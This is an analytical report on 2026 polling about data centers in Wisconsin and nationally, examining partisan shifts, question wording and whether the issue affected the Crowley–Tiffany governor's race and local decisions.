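Party cues and distrust of AI are the best-supported explanations, but neither explains the whole pattern. Distrust of AI gives people in every party a reason to oppose data centers, so it can explain why independents moved and why most Republicans were also opposed. It can't easily explain why Democrats moved so much further than Republicans. Party cues can explain that difference, but they don't explain the independents' shift or the Republican opposition well.

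A rough calculation shows how large that problem is. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Suppose these were the AI skeptics, and opposition to data centers rose 20 points over the winter, only among them, as they came to associate data centers with AI. Opposition would then have risen by about 16 points among all Democrats and 12 among all Republicans. It actually rose by 29 points among Democrats and 2 among Republicans.

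Party cues could explain the rest. If Democrats also reacted against Trump's support for data centers, while some Republicans gave the projects the benefit of the doubt because of it, the first rise would come mostly from Democrats. Republicans might then have caught up a little in the spring, as their confidence in Trump weakened and some of their own politicians began to object. This account fits most of the results, but it was put together after they were known, and an explanation with two adjustable causes can fit almost any pattern.

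Under this explanation, Republicans who don't identify with Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement should have turned against data centers sooner than those who do. Marquette could check this without new interviews because its pollsters already ask for opinions of the movement. In March, 88% of Republicans favorable to the movement approved of the attacks on Iran, compared with 28% of other Republicans. The March release gives no such breakdown for data centers.

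The second group would have included only about 85 people, with a margin of error of around 14 points, too few to detect a small difference. But if Republican opposition was lower because Republicans were following Trump, the difference shouldn't be small. The July results are weak evidence for that explanation. Between February and July, opposition rose 15 points among conservatives but hardly at all among the very conservative, who are probably the president's most loyal supporters.

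## Comparing the result with other polls and other questions

In August 2026, Marquette's pollsters also asked Wisconsin voters whether they favored or opposed "a ban on data center construction for at least a year". 67% were in favor and 33% were opposed. In the same survey, 78% said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits.

| Group | Costs outweigh benefits | Favor a ban | Difference (points) |
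|---|---|---|---|
| All registered voters | 78% | 67% | 11 |
| Republicans | 64% | 53% | 11 |
| Independents | 80% | 67% | 13 |
| Democrats | 94% | 83% | 11 |

The 11-point difference among all voters is too large to attribute to chance. Even if separate halves of the sample answered the two questions, the margin of error for the difference would be about 7 points. The difference is nearly the same in every party, which leaves Democrats 30 points above Republicans on both questions. Republicans in the sample favored a ban by 53% to 46%, a lead small enough that Republican voters as a whole could be evenly divided.

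Someone can think data centers do more harm than good and still oppose a ban. A voter might want each town to decide, or might not want to halt a campus that already employs thousands of construction workers. The question doesn't specify whether a ban would cover projects already under way.

At least 11% of voters must be opponents who reject a ban. The true share is probably a little higher, because a few people who see net benefits may also support a ban. If one in ten of them does, the share is about 13%, and five out of six opponents support a ban.

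The cost-benefit question doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Supporting a ban indicates stronger opposition, and most opponents of data centers do support one. But the pollsters didn't mention that a ban might reduce jobs or tax revenue, and support would probably have been lower if they had.

### Wisconsin and the country

Marquette has asked adults nationwide a similar cost-benefit question since January 2026. The table pairs each national figure (Marquette Law School Poll, 2026) with the closest Wisconsin survey.

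| Wisconsin survey | Opposition | National survey | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 11–19 | 70% | January 21–28 | 62% |
| March 11–18 | 69% | April 8–16 | 69% |
| – | – | May 20–26 | 71% |
| July 8–16 | 76% | July 22–29 | 73% |

Majorities still opposed data centers in a September 2–9 survey of 1,023 adults (Franklin 2026, *New Marquette Law School national survey finds Democrats expand lead*).

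The two series differ in wording and methods. The national question begins with the statement that companies are "investing billions of dollars around the country" in data centers "to run artificial intelligence and other applications". The Wisconsin question doesn't mention AI or money. The national sample also includes adults who aren't registered to vote, and all respondents to the national poll answer online.

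April's 69% includes the half of the sample whose question named Google and Meta. July's question didn't name the companies, so it is better to compare July with the 67% from the other half of April's sample. By that comparison, the national figure rose 6 points from April to July, rather than 4.

Across the three pairs in the table, opposition averaged almost 4 points higher in Wisconsin than nationally, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Most of the difference comes from the first pair, whose surveys were about three weeks apart at a time when opinion may have been changing quickly. Wisconsin voters may be slightly more opposed than other Americans, but they aren't outliers. Franklin told Wisconsin Public Radio (2026) in April that there was "pretty much bipartisan skepticism, both here in Wisconsin and nationally".

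Wisconsin differed from the country mainly among Democrats. In July, 88% of Wisconsin Democrats said the costs were greater, compared with 80% of Democrats nationally, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The shares in Wisconsin and nationally were 67% and 66% among Republicans, and 71% and 72% among independents. The gap among Democrats accounts for the whole 3-point difference between the state and the country that month.

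Republican opposition in Wisconsin rose 12 points between February and July, but the small samples made it hard to be sure the rise was real. It probably was, because Republican opposition nationally rose 13 points between January and July, from 53% to 66%. Democratic opposition nationally rose 10 points over the same period, from 70% to 80%.

The national series has no autumn figure, so it can't show whether Democrats elsewhere moved as sharply over the winter as Wisconsin's did. National Democrats were at 70% in late January, about halfway between the 56% of Wisconsin Democrats in October and the 85% in February. Opposition among Democrats may already have been rising across the country, or Democrats elsewhere may have been more opposed from the start.

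### A data center in one's own community

Many other pollsters have asked whether people would accept a data center near them. Heatmap News, which covers climate and energy, found the most opposition. In August, 75% of its respondents somewhat or strongly opposed building one in their community (Moen, 2026, *In a big way, data centers are underwater with the public*). In March, Gallup found that about seven in ten respondents opposed an AI data center in their area (The Washington Times, 2026).

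*Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that Navigator Research, a progressive project that tests political messages, found less opposition in September. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published after the November elections, also found less. Rasmussen has a reputation for leaning Republican, but its result is within a point of Navigator's.

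The table also includes the survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, the Economist/YouGov poll in YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026), and a July poll reported in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

| Poll | When in 2026 | People asked | Location in the question | Opposed |
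|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in The Washington Times | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | Their area | about 70% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | Their area | 61% |
| Poll in the Washington Examiner | July | Americans | Within 3 miles of home | 41% |
| Heatmap, in Moen | August | Americans | Their community | 75% |
| YouGov | August 28–31 | Americans | Their community | nearly two-thirds |
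| Navigator, in Boudreau | September | Americans | Their community | 58% |
| Rasmussen Reports | November | Voters | Near them | 57% |

The results range from 41% to 75%, and the dates don't explain the differences. The lowest figure comes from the question about the nearest data center, one three miles away. People are unlikely to object less to a data center at that distance than to one somewhere in their community, so the answer options probably matter more than the distance. For example, fewer people will say they are opposed when a question includes a neutral option than when it offers only degrees of support and opposition.

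Pollsters can also get different results from nearly the same question. In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% of adults called AI bad for society (Guskin, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*), compared with 70% in Marquette's national poll in July. A difference of several points between two organizations' data center results therefore doesn't show that opinion has changed. Comparing results within one organization's series is much safer.

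The ABC and YouGov polls both included questions about data centers in the country and in the respondent's own community. In the ABC poll, about two-thirds opposed building new data centers in the United States, and more opposed building them in their own community. In the YouGov poll, nearly two-thirds opposed local construction, while 51% said new data centers were bad for the country and 20% said they were good. Some people evidently accept data centers as long as they are built somewhere else. Marquette's question is about data centers in Wisconsin generally, so its results can't show how many voters hold that view.

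Navigator's regional results are consistent with Wisconsin being fairly typical. In the Midwest, 62% opposed a local data center and 30% supported one, compared with 58% opposed nationally. By party, opposition was 63% among Democrats, 56% among independents and 53% among Republicans. Annenberg found a similar pattern, with 69% of Democrats, 53% of independents and 54% of Republicans opposed. In both polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was much smaller than in Wisconsin.

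Like Marquette's poll in Wisconsin, Annenberg's found more opposition among younger adults than older ones. Opposition was 70% among adults under 30 and 57% among those 65 and over.

The Washington Times reports that 56% of Democrats, 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans in Gallup's poll had a "not in my backyard" attitude. These figures probably count only people who were strongly opposed, because all three are below the seven in ten who were opposed overall.

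The national polls differ on which party has moved most. Between January and July, opposition in the poll that specified three miles rose from 33% to 53% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, but only from 26% to 33% among Trump voters. Wisconsin showed a similar pattern over the winter. In Marquette's national surveys, however, Republicans moved at least as much as Democrats over the same months.

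### A second poll of Wisconsin voters

The most useful comparison is with a TIPP Insights poll taken in Wisconsin the same week as Marquette's August survey. TIPP interviewed 1,434 registered voters from August 14 to 18 for the League of American Workers, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. According to The Daily Signal, 66% had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 15% had a favorable one.

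TIPP's 66% is lower than Marquette's 78% mainly because 19% of TIPP's respondents gave neither answer, while Marquette's question led nearly everyone to choose. Among TIPP respondents who did have an opinion, 66 out of every 81, or 81%, were unfavorable, so the two polls agree closely about which way voters lean.

The same adjustment works nationally. YouGov found that 51% of people call new data centers bad for the country and 20% call them good, so 72% of those with an opinion are negative. Marquette's national figure a month earlier was 73%. These matches could be partly luck, but they suggest that people without a firm view split roughly as everyone else does when they have to choose.

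TIPP found a much smaller party gap, with unfavorable views at 70% among Democrats, 71% among independents and 58% among Republicans. Steve Cortes, who founded the League, said the issue "seems to ignore most traditional partisan/demographic battle lines". That fits TIPP's 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans, but not Marquette's 30-point gap that week. Marquette's party groups in August were small, but its September survey found an even wider gap. Asking about costs and benefits may bring out party differences more than asking for a general opinion.

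Cortes had also hired the same firm to survey Wisconsin in November 2025, when 47% of voters approved of data center projects and 36% disapproved (Cortes 2026, *Data Centers, Polling, November Elections, and the Way Forward*). Disapproval rose by 30 points over the next nine months, compared with a 23-point rise in opposition between Marquette's October and August surveys. In Navigator's national polls, opposition to a local data center rose by a similar amount, from 32% in December to 58% in September, and strong opposition rose from 17% to 36%.

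TIPP's November result is good evidence that the rise in Wisconsin was real, because it comes from a different pollster and a different question. It also eases the concern that Marquette's October wording exaggerated the rise. The clause about Microsoft would have done that only if it lowered opposition, but TIPP found even less opposition a few weeks later. Among people with an opinion, 43% disapproved, compared with 55% in Marquette's poll. If anything, this suggests that the clause raised opposition, in which case the true rise was larger than the published one.

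This evidence is far from conclusive, since approving of "projects" isn't the same as thinking the benefits outweigh the costs. In the autumn, when few people had thought much about data centers, small differences between questions may have mattered more than they did by August. The safest reading is that Wisconsin opinion was still unsettled enough in late 2025 that one reasonable question produced a majority against data centers and another produced more approval than disapproval. By August 2026, both questions produced large majorities against them.

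The League's poll deserves some caution because its sponsor has a stake in the subject. Cortes argues that data centers could decide the governor's race and that technology companies should pay communities far more. The published results also differ, with Cortes putting approval at 19% and The Daily Signal putting favorable opinion at 15%. The poll may have included two questions, or someone may have confused the favorable share with the 19% who had no opinion. Either way, the difference is too small to affect the main result.

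### What people are unsure about

From July 20 to August 9, Pew Research Center asked 10,548 adults about particular effects of data centers. The table gives the share who called data centers "mostly bad" for each, as reported in *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026).

| Effect | January 2026 | August 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 39% | 54% | +15 |
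| Household energy costs | 38% | 50% | +12 |
| Quality of life for people nearby | 30% | 49% | +19 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | +9 |
| Tax revenue in the area | 12% | 21% | +9 |

These shares are lower than Marquette's partly because many of Pew's respondents were unfamiliar with data centers or unsure. Only 4% thought data centers were mostly good for the environment, and the share was the same for energy costs and for quality of life nearby.

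The share of Americans who think data centers harm quality of life rose 19 points, the largest increase. Marquette's February list of costs had no option for this concern, so the pollsters could easily have missed it. The shares who see harm to jobs and taxes rose less and are still minorities, but these are the benefits that Wisconsin voters named most often.

Almost nobody is undecided on Marquette's question, but people answering Pew's can move from unsure to negative without ever having held a positive view. Much of the change may have come from such people. A CBS News poll in June also found more people opposed to data centers in their area than in favor, while few said they knew a lot about them (*More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, 2026).

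The polling center AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute asked about the environmental impact of AI, a broader subject than data centers. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports the results, released in September: 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase. Concern about the environment is therefore a plausible reason that Wisconsin Democrats' opinions of data centers shifted more than Republicans' did, although the poll doesn't show that this concern changed anyone's opinion of data centers.

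The reasons people give depend on the question as much as their opinions do. In Gallup's poll, 14% gave a generally negative view of AI as a reason for concern. In Marquette's February survey, 45% chose "AI is not something we should develop" from a list. If Gallup's respondents answered in their own words, as the variety of reasons suggests, the list probably accounts for much of the difference, because many people will pick a reason they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

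### Whether opposition is conditional

In *Guest opinion*, Rob Smith and Devan Patel (2026), fellows at the Joseph Rainey Center for Public Policy, a think tank, write that voters' views may be more complicated than being for or against data centers. They discuss the August Democratic primary for governor, which David Crowley narrowly won despite opposing a statewide moratorium. In the Marquette survey that began the day after the primary, 83% of Democrats favored a one-year ban. But people choose a candidate for many reasons, so the primary result is weak evidence of their views on data centers.

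Polls can test more directly whether opposition is conditional. If it is, many opponents should see some value in data centers, and a good number should change their minds when a project meets their conditions.

There is strong evidence that many opponents see some value in data centers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, hired Morning Consult to survey 2,202 registered voters nationally from July 17 to 19. The results in ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) show what happens when a question includes a middle option:

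| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Data centers provide important benefits, and communities should support building them | 14% |
| Data centers provide benefits, but should disclose energy use and follow stronger rules | 42% |
| The costs outweigh the benefits, and communities should limit construction | 29% |
| Not sure | 15% |

In Morning Consult's poll, 29% said the costs of data centers were greater. Less than a week later, 73% of adults said so in Marquette's national poll. Even if everyone who was unsure in Morning Consult's poll would have said the costs were greater in Marquette's, at least 29% of people would have to tell Morning Consult that data centers provide benefits and tell Marquette that the costs are greater. That is about two in five of those who told Marquette the costs were greater.

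These people's answers are consistent, because data centers can provide benefits that are smaller than their costs, and respondents could choose ARI's middle option whichever they thought was greater. That option also combines a mild statement with two rules that few people would object to. The third option is harder to agree with, because respondents must both think the costs are greater and want limits on construction. The wording therefore favored the middle answer, which is also close to what ARI campaigns for.

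ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) leads with the finding that 71% of voters want stronger rules or limits on construction, which is the sum of the second and third answers. A developer could add the first and second answers instead and report, just as accurately, that 56% of voters think data centers provide benefits.

Other questions about conditions have similar problems. In TIPP's Wisconsin poll, 79% of voters said companies that build data centers should have to compensate communities. At least 45% of voters must therefore both dislike data centers and want compensation. People can want compensation without wanting the data centers if they expect them to be built anyway.

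In an August poll by The Center Square, 68% of voters said communities should be able to limit data centers that strain electricity, water, land or infrastructure. This is evidence of support for local control, but not of support for projects that avoid the strain.

A stronger argument for data centers doesn't necessarily persuade people either. In June, The Center Square and Noble Predictive Insights asked voters to weigh the strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure against national security and competition with China. In that poll, 54% said data centers weren't worth the strain, 29% said building more of them was important for security and competition, and 17% weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, about 65% were against, somewhat fewer than in Marquette's national surveys.

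Someone could also honestly claim to support data centers while setting conditions that rule out nearly every one in Wisconsin. Cortes, for example, says that the country needs more data centers, but wants large upfront payments to communities, shares in the companies for local people, and no building on productive farmland. The Port Washington campus is mostly on former farmland, so it would fail the last condition no matter how much Vantage paid.

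The condition that developers pay for their own power is easier to meet. Vantage and Meta had both made large commitments of this kind by the end of 2025, and opposition in Wisconsin rose anyway. This is only weak evidence that such promises aren't enough to satisfy opponents, because many voters won't have heard the terms, and some who have will doubt that the companies will cover every cost.

A split-sample experiment could test this properly. Pollsters would describe the same proposed data center to all respondents but tell only half of them that the developer must pay for all the new power plants and lines it needs. If that information lowered opposition by 20 points, the conditional view would be right about a large group of voters. If opposition hardly changed, worries about who pays for power would probably matter less than many companies and politicians assume.

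## Judging how much the issue counts in elections

A large majority can share an opinion without it changing many votes, because voters choose between candidates who hold positions on many subjects. Salience is how much an issue matters to a voter compared with other issues. Someone who dislikes data centers but cares more about grocery prices will probably vote for whoever seems better on prices. Even a voter who cares most about data centers has no reason to switch if both candidates seem equally wary of them, or if the voter already supported the warier candidate.

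### Where data centers rank

In August 2026 the Marquette Law School Poll asked voters which of ten issues mattered most to them "right now" and which came second.

| Issue | Ranked first | Ranked second | First or second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation and cost of living | 43% | 19% | 62% |
| Immigration and border security | 12% | 11% | 23% |
| Health insurance | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Jobs and the economy | 7% | 17% | 24% |
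| Property taxes | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| Housing costs | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| Data centers | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| Abortion policy | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Public schools | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Local crime | 1% | 5% | 6% |

In the same survey, 78% of voters said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. Only 5% of voters ranked data centers first, so at most about one in 16 of those opponents did. If the pollsters asked the whole sample, that 5% is about 45 people, and the true share could be roughly 3% to 7%.

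Two weeks before the election, Martinez reported that Franklin called the contrast a "real paradox". Franklin said campaigns had bet on the issue, but "I remain skeptical that it's the pivotal issue this year." In August, he had said the question was whether any candidate could "credibly claim" to address voters' economic worries, according to FOX6 News' *Marquette poll*.

The ranking could understate how much data centers matter. Someone who blames them for a higher electric bill might well choose inflation instead. Five of the ten options concern money in some way, and 72% of voters put one of those first. An issue can also rank low and still matter in campaigns. Abortion policy ranked slightly below data centers, but it has featured in Wisconsin elections for years.

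Still, most voters who wanted to express strong feelings about data centers had two chances to do so, and 88% of voters used neither.

### The Democratic primary

Governor Tony Evers did not run for a third term, so both parties had to choose new candidates. In the July Marquette Law School Poll, Francesca Hong, a state representative from Madison and a democratic socialist, led the Democratic field with 26%. Former lieutenant governor Mandela Barnes had 15%, and 45% of Democratic primary voters were undecided.

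David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, had dropped out by then. He re-entered the race on July 18, the day after Lieutenant Governor Sara Rodriguez left it, and beat Hong by 3,673 votes on August 11, according to *Crowley beats Tiffany to become first Black governor in Wisconsin history* (Ross, 2026).

Crowley wanted to leave decisions to local leaders, The Daily Signal reported. His opposition to a statewide moratorium put him at odds with most Democrats, but he still won. It may have lost him votes that his other advantages made up for. Ross credits the win to a surge of money, Evers's endorsement, Barnes's withdrawal and missteps by Hong.

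If 1,837 of Crowley's voters had chosen Hong instead, Hong would have won the primary by one vote. With a margin that small, an issue that matters to very few people can change who is on the November ballot. But almost anything else could have changed the result too, so nobody can say that data centers nearly changed it.

### "Data Center David Crowley"

The Republican nominee, Tom Tiffany, represented northern Wisconsin in Congress. In January 2026 he voted for a bill to speed up data center construction and called data centers "exciting new technology", according to *Wisconsin GOP Candidate Is Exploiting the Data Center Backlash to Hit Solar* (Baram, 2026). By May he was promising to repeal the state tax breaks that attract them. Between January and May, two Marquette surveys had put opposition at about 70%. Tiffany may have been responding to those results, to what he heard from voters,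 or to both.

A week after the primary, Tiffany began airing an ad that called his opponent "Data Center David Crowley". It used video from a November 2025 candidate forum where Crowley said Wisconsin could become an AI and data hub "not only for the entire country, but for the entire globe". The narrator warned of lakes running dry and farms paved over, and said Crowley wouldn't roll back tax incentives.

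The video and the charge about tax incentives had a factual basis. Crowley had not ruled out incentives, though he said they should depend on measurable returns for the state. The warning about lakes had much less basis, since the largest campuses are expected to use little water on site.

The ad also said that "the people building" data centers were funding Crowley's campaign. Viewers probably took this to mean technology companies, since the next line was about Big Tech winning. But the phrase could also describe construction workers, and unions representing operating engineers, electricians and carpenters endorsed Crowley.

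Crowley's campaign replied by pointing to Tiffany's votes in Congress. According to Martinez, these included a vote for President Trump's 2025 spending bill, which contained tax breaks for companies building data centers. Each campaign used evidence to try to convince voters that the other candidate was friendly to the industry.

By autumn, Tiffany's and Crowley's stated policies had become quite similar. Tiffany promised to end state subsidies, give communities the final say, protect farmland, make developers cover their costs and ban nondisclosure agreements. Baram reports that Crowley began insisting on an absolute local veto early in the summer, and saying that developers should pay for all the grid and other infrastructure they need. The clearest remaining difference was over tax incentives.

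This similarity limited how many votes the issue could change. Both candidates promised that communities would have local control and that developers would pay their own costs, so a voter who wanted both had to decide which candidate to believe. The similarity also makes the vote a poor measure of the issue's influence, because opposition to data centers may have changed what both candidates promised without changing which of them won.

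### What the polls found during the campaign

In August, it was reasonable to think the ad could work. Crowley and Tiffany were tied at 44% among registered voters, and 38% said they hadn't heard enough about Crowley to have an opinion of him, compared with 18% for Tiffany. Nearly half of independents (47%) were undecided about the race, and 80% of independents thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, so an attack on this issue might have appealed to them.

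The table shows how the race developed. The September and October figures come from Conway.

| Interview dates | Likely voters: Crowley | Likely voters: Tiffany | Registered voters: Crowley | Registered voters: Tiffany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 12–20 | 49% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| September 16–23 | 49% | 46% | 46% | 45% |
| October 14–22 | 51% | 44% | 47% | 44% |

Most of the August interviews probably took place before many people had seen the ad, which began running on August 18. Crowley's lead among likely voters then fell from 5 points to 3. Among registered voters, he went from a tie to a 1-point lead. By October, he led by 7 points among likely voters.

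The surveys show no sign of a decisive effect, but they couldn't have detected a modest one. The margin of error on each lead among likely voters is about 9 points, so the margin on the change from one survey to the next is about 13. If an ad had caused Crowley to lose 3 points, the change would be too small to detect in these figures.

The best evidence that the ad hurt Crowley comes from independents. Among those likely to vote, his support fell from 55% in August to 44% in September, just after the ads began. But each survey included only about 65 such voters, so an 11-point drop could easily be chance. By October, the undecided share had fallen from 38% to 18%, and Crowley had gained 12 points, to 56%, while Tiffany had gained 8. If the ad did hurt Crowley among independents in September, the effect didn't last.

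Party loyalty left Tiffany with few other voters to win over. Democrats opposed data centers the most, but 98% of Democratic likely voters supported Crowley in both August and October. Most Republicans who disliked data centers already supported Tiffany.

In the October survey, more voters named Crowley than Tiffany as the candidate who would do more about data centers, health care costs and education, while more named Tiffany on taxes. After two months of advertising, Tiffany had not persuaded voters that he was the stronger candidate on data centers, the subject he had chosen to attack.

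That result is less damning than it seems, because voters tend to give their preferred candidate the benefit of the doubt on most issues, and Crowley was ahead. Tiffany's lead on taxes shows that voters made some distinctions between issues, but Crowley's advantage on data centers might have been larger without the ads. The phrase "do more about data centers" is also a little ambiguous, though with opposition this high, most people presumably took it to mean limiting them or making them pay.

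### The result

Crowley won on November 3, and Tiffany conceded that night, according to MPR News' *Democrat David Crowley declares victory in Wisconsin governor's race over Trump ally* (2026). The final count was 1,441,175 votes to 1,227,984, or 53.9% to 45.9%. Crowley's 8-point margin was close to the 7-point lead he held among likely voters in Marquette's last survey.

Tiffany lost even though he and other Republicans spent $123.6 million of the record $195 million that WisPolitics tracked in the race, according to Ross. Both figures cover spending on every subject, so they don't show how much Republicans spent on data center ads.

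### How many votes the issue could have moved

About 2.67 million people voted for governor. If 5% of them ranked data centers first, as registered voters did in August, they numbered about 134,000. Each person who switches from one major candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. The effect on the margin is therefore:

change in margin (in points) = 2 × 5 × net share who switch

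The net share is the fraction of the 134,000 who switch toward one candidate minus the fraction who switch toward the other. If 30% switched to Crowley and 20% to Tiffany, the net share would be 10%, and the margin would shift 1 point toward Crowley.

| Net share who switch | Voters | Change in margin (votes) | Change in margin (points) | A race with about that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13,400 | 26,700 | 1.0 | Governor, 2018 |
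| 34% | 45,500 | 90,900 | 3.4 | Governor, 2022 |
| 80% | 107,000 | 213,900 | 8.0 | Governor, 2026 |

So an issue that only 5% of voters rank first could have decided the 2018 election if one in ten of them had switched in the same direction. It could also have decided Wisconsin's last three presidential elections, each won by less than a point. This is the strongest reason for a campaign to take the issue seriously, and it holds even if no other voters care about data centers.

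Reversing the 2026 result would have required a net 80% of these 134,000 voters to switch from Crowley to Tiffany. That was probably impossible, because only about 72,000 of them voted for Crowley if they split like the rest of the electorate. If all 72,000 had switched, Crowley would still have won by about 69,000 votes.

The same arithmetic applies to the idea that data centers won the election for Crowley. At least 107,000 of the 134,000 would have had to switch from Tiffany to Crowley. Given how the parties differ on data centers, people who care most about the issue are more likely to be Democrats than Republicans, so probably far fewer than 107,000 of them supported Tiffany to begin with.

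Only some of these assumptions are generous. Actual voters may not have had the same priorities as registered voters in August. If 7% of voters ranked data centers first, the upper end of the margin of error, the net share needed falls from 80% to 57%. Including those who ranked the issue second brings the group to 12% of voters, or about 321,000, and lowers the net share needed to a third. That is easier to imagine, but voters who ranked the issue second care more about something else, and few people in either party were willing to cross over. A voter who stays home instead of switching changes the margin by only one vote rather than two.

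### Explaining an eight-point win

President Trump's unpopularity explains the result more easily. His approval among Wisconsin's registered voters fell from 46% in October 2025 to 37% a year later. Among independents, 14% approved and 79% disapproved, according to *David Crowley is the favorite to win the race for governor* (Shafer, 2026). Shafer, a Milwaukee columnist, listed the national mood as the first reason for Crowley's lead and noted that a president's party usually does badly in midterm elections.

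Tiffany had voted with Trump 100% of the time, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS Wisconsin, *Crowley's victory sets up a general election match with Tiffany* (2026). Crowley made that allegiance a main theme, while Tiffany ran on returning a surplus of roughly $3 billion to taxpayers, according to CBS News' *Wisconsin could elect its first Black governor* (2026). After the election, CBS News' *Democrat David Crowley wins Wisconsin governor's race, defeating Trump ally Tom Tiffany* (2026) said Crowley had successfully tied Tiffany to the president.

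Democrats also did well far from Wisconsin's data center disputes. They won 24 of the 36 governor's races nationwide, taking six seats from Republicans. A national cause fits these results better than anything specific to Crowley and Tiffany.

Comparing Crowley's result with those of Democrats in Wisconsin's other statewide races that day gives a rough check on whether the ads hurt him. The ads were about him, so if they lost him many votes, he should have done noticeably worse than the other Democrats.

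| Office | Democrat | Republican | Democratic lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | 54.6% | 45.3% | 9.3 |
| Governor | 53.9% | 45.9% | 8.0 |
| Secretary of state | 50.6% | 45.6% | 5.0 |
| Treasurer | 51.8% | 48.2% | 3.6 |

Crowley did better than two of the three. He finished 1.3 points behind Attorney General Josh Kaul, who had the advantage of being the incumbent. The Democratic candidate for treasurer ran against a Republican incumbent. No race makes a perfect comparison, and Crowley might have won by more without the ads. But if the ads lost him 5 points or more, he would have won by at least 13 without them, well ahead of every other Democrat in the table, and nothing else about the race suggests he would have done that well.

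This check can't detect an effect that helped all Democrats equally. Trump supported data centers, so voters angry about them might have turned against Republicans in general. His falling approval and the data center backlash would then overlap, and it would be a mistake to credit one rather than the other.

Data centers are unlikely to have been a large part of the president's decline in approval, given the timing and voters' other opinions. Shafer reports that in October more than 90% of Wisconsin voters said gas prices had gone up, and more than 80% said grocery prices had. He also reports that 42% said they were worse off than a year earlier, while 16% said they were better off. Large majorities also thought the war with Iran hadn't been worth it. People notice these things every week, and any of them could have lowered a president's approval by several points.

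### A post-election survey

The best evidence that the issue did help Democrats comes from a survey Hart Research conducted after the election. Climate Power, an advocacy group that backs Democrats, published the findings in a memo, which NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) summarizes. Voters in battleground districts around the country favored Democrats over Republicans on AI data centers by 21 points, whereas neither party had an advantage in August. Voters also said, by 56% to 20%, that Trump and the Republicans had put data centers ahead of the American people.

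According to the memo, voters blamed data centers for worsening energy prices more than any other factor, including oil and gas companies and Trump. If that is also true in Wisconsin, some of the 43% who ranked inflation first may have been thinking partly of data centers, though they are not included in the 5% figure. Marquette's February survey supports this only weakly, since it found at most a modest link between concern about electricity costs and opposition to data centers, but it was conducted before most of the campaign advertising.

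According to figures the memo cites from AdImpact, a company that tracks political ads, spending on ads mentioning AI data centers totaled $311 million in 137 races. Democrats spent $234 million of it and Republicans $71 million. Wisconsin's best-known data center ad, in which a Republican attacked a Democrat, was therefore not typical. Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, so they probably gained some advantage.

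An advantage on an issue doesn't necessarily win votes, however. Someone who decided in June to vote against Republicans because of gas prices might tell a pollster in November that Democrats are better on data centers too. To show that the issue won votes, the survey would have to identify people who changed their minds because of it. The 21-point figure also covers districts in many states, so it can't show what happened in Wisconsin, where the Democrat was the one on video praising data centers.

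Climate Power also has an interest in the answer. In August it urged Democratic campaigns and possible 2028 presidential candidates to exploit the backlash, according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026). Three months later it reported that the strategy had worked. This interest is a reason to be more careful with the claim that dislike of data centers brought Democrats votes. It doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Hart's finding that voters dislike data centers agrees with nearly every other poll.

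After the November 2025 elections, Fortune (2025) wrote that the results suggested data centers had mattered to voters, especially in states where companies were planning large new ones, but that no exit polls yet showed whether people had voted with the issue in mind. Candidates who criticize something unpopular often win when their party is doing well anyway, so their victories alone are weak evidence that the issue influenced votes.

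## Tracing the effect on local and state decisions

Public opinion can affect data centers without changing an election result, because officials who expect voters to object may reject a project or demand better terms. Several levels of government each control different aspects of these projects.

### Who decides

Cities, villages and towns have the most direct control over data centers because they regulate how owners use land. Their zoning rules can limit data centers to certain areas or prohibit them, according to *Municipal Regulation of Data Centers* (2026), a newsletter from the Wisconsin law firm Boardman Clark. Municipalities also decide whether to create a tax incremental district for a project.

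Developers can sometimes choose which municipality they deal with. If a site is in a town, a neighboring city or village may annex it and apply its own zoning, as Beaver Dam did with land for Meta's campus. Isthmus, a Madison newspaper, cites a 2023 state survey that found no zoning in 20% of towns and 25% of villages. Boardman Clark has heard that developers particularly like unzoned towns near high-voltage lines.

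Local governments have less control over a project once the developer has applied for a building permit, because the developer can usually finish under the rules in effect at that time. Residents therefore have far more influence while a project is still a proposal than after construction begins.

The Public Service Commission regulates what utilities charge and build, but it does not issue permits for data centers. Utilities must serve any data center in their territory, so the commission mostly decides who pays. It reviews power plants one at a time. Lawmakers abolished the state's 20-year energy plans in 1998 and left most planning to the utilities, according to Kiefer's *Data Center Boom Fuels Debate Over How to Plan Wisconsin’s Energy Future* (2026). The legislature and governor control the sales tax exemption and can change the powers of everyone else.

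### Moratoriums

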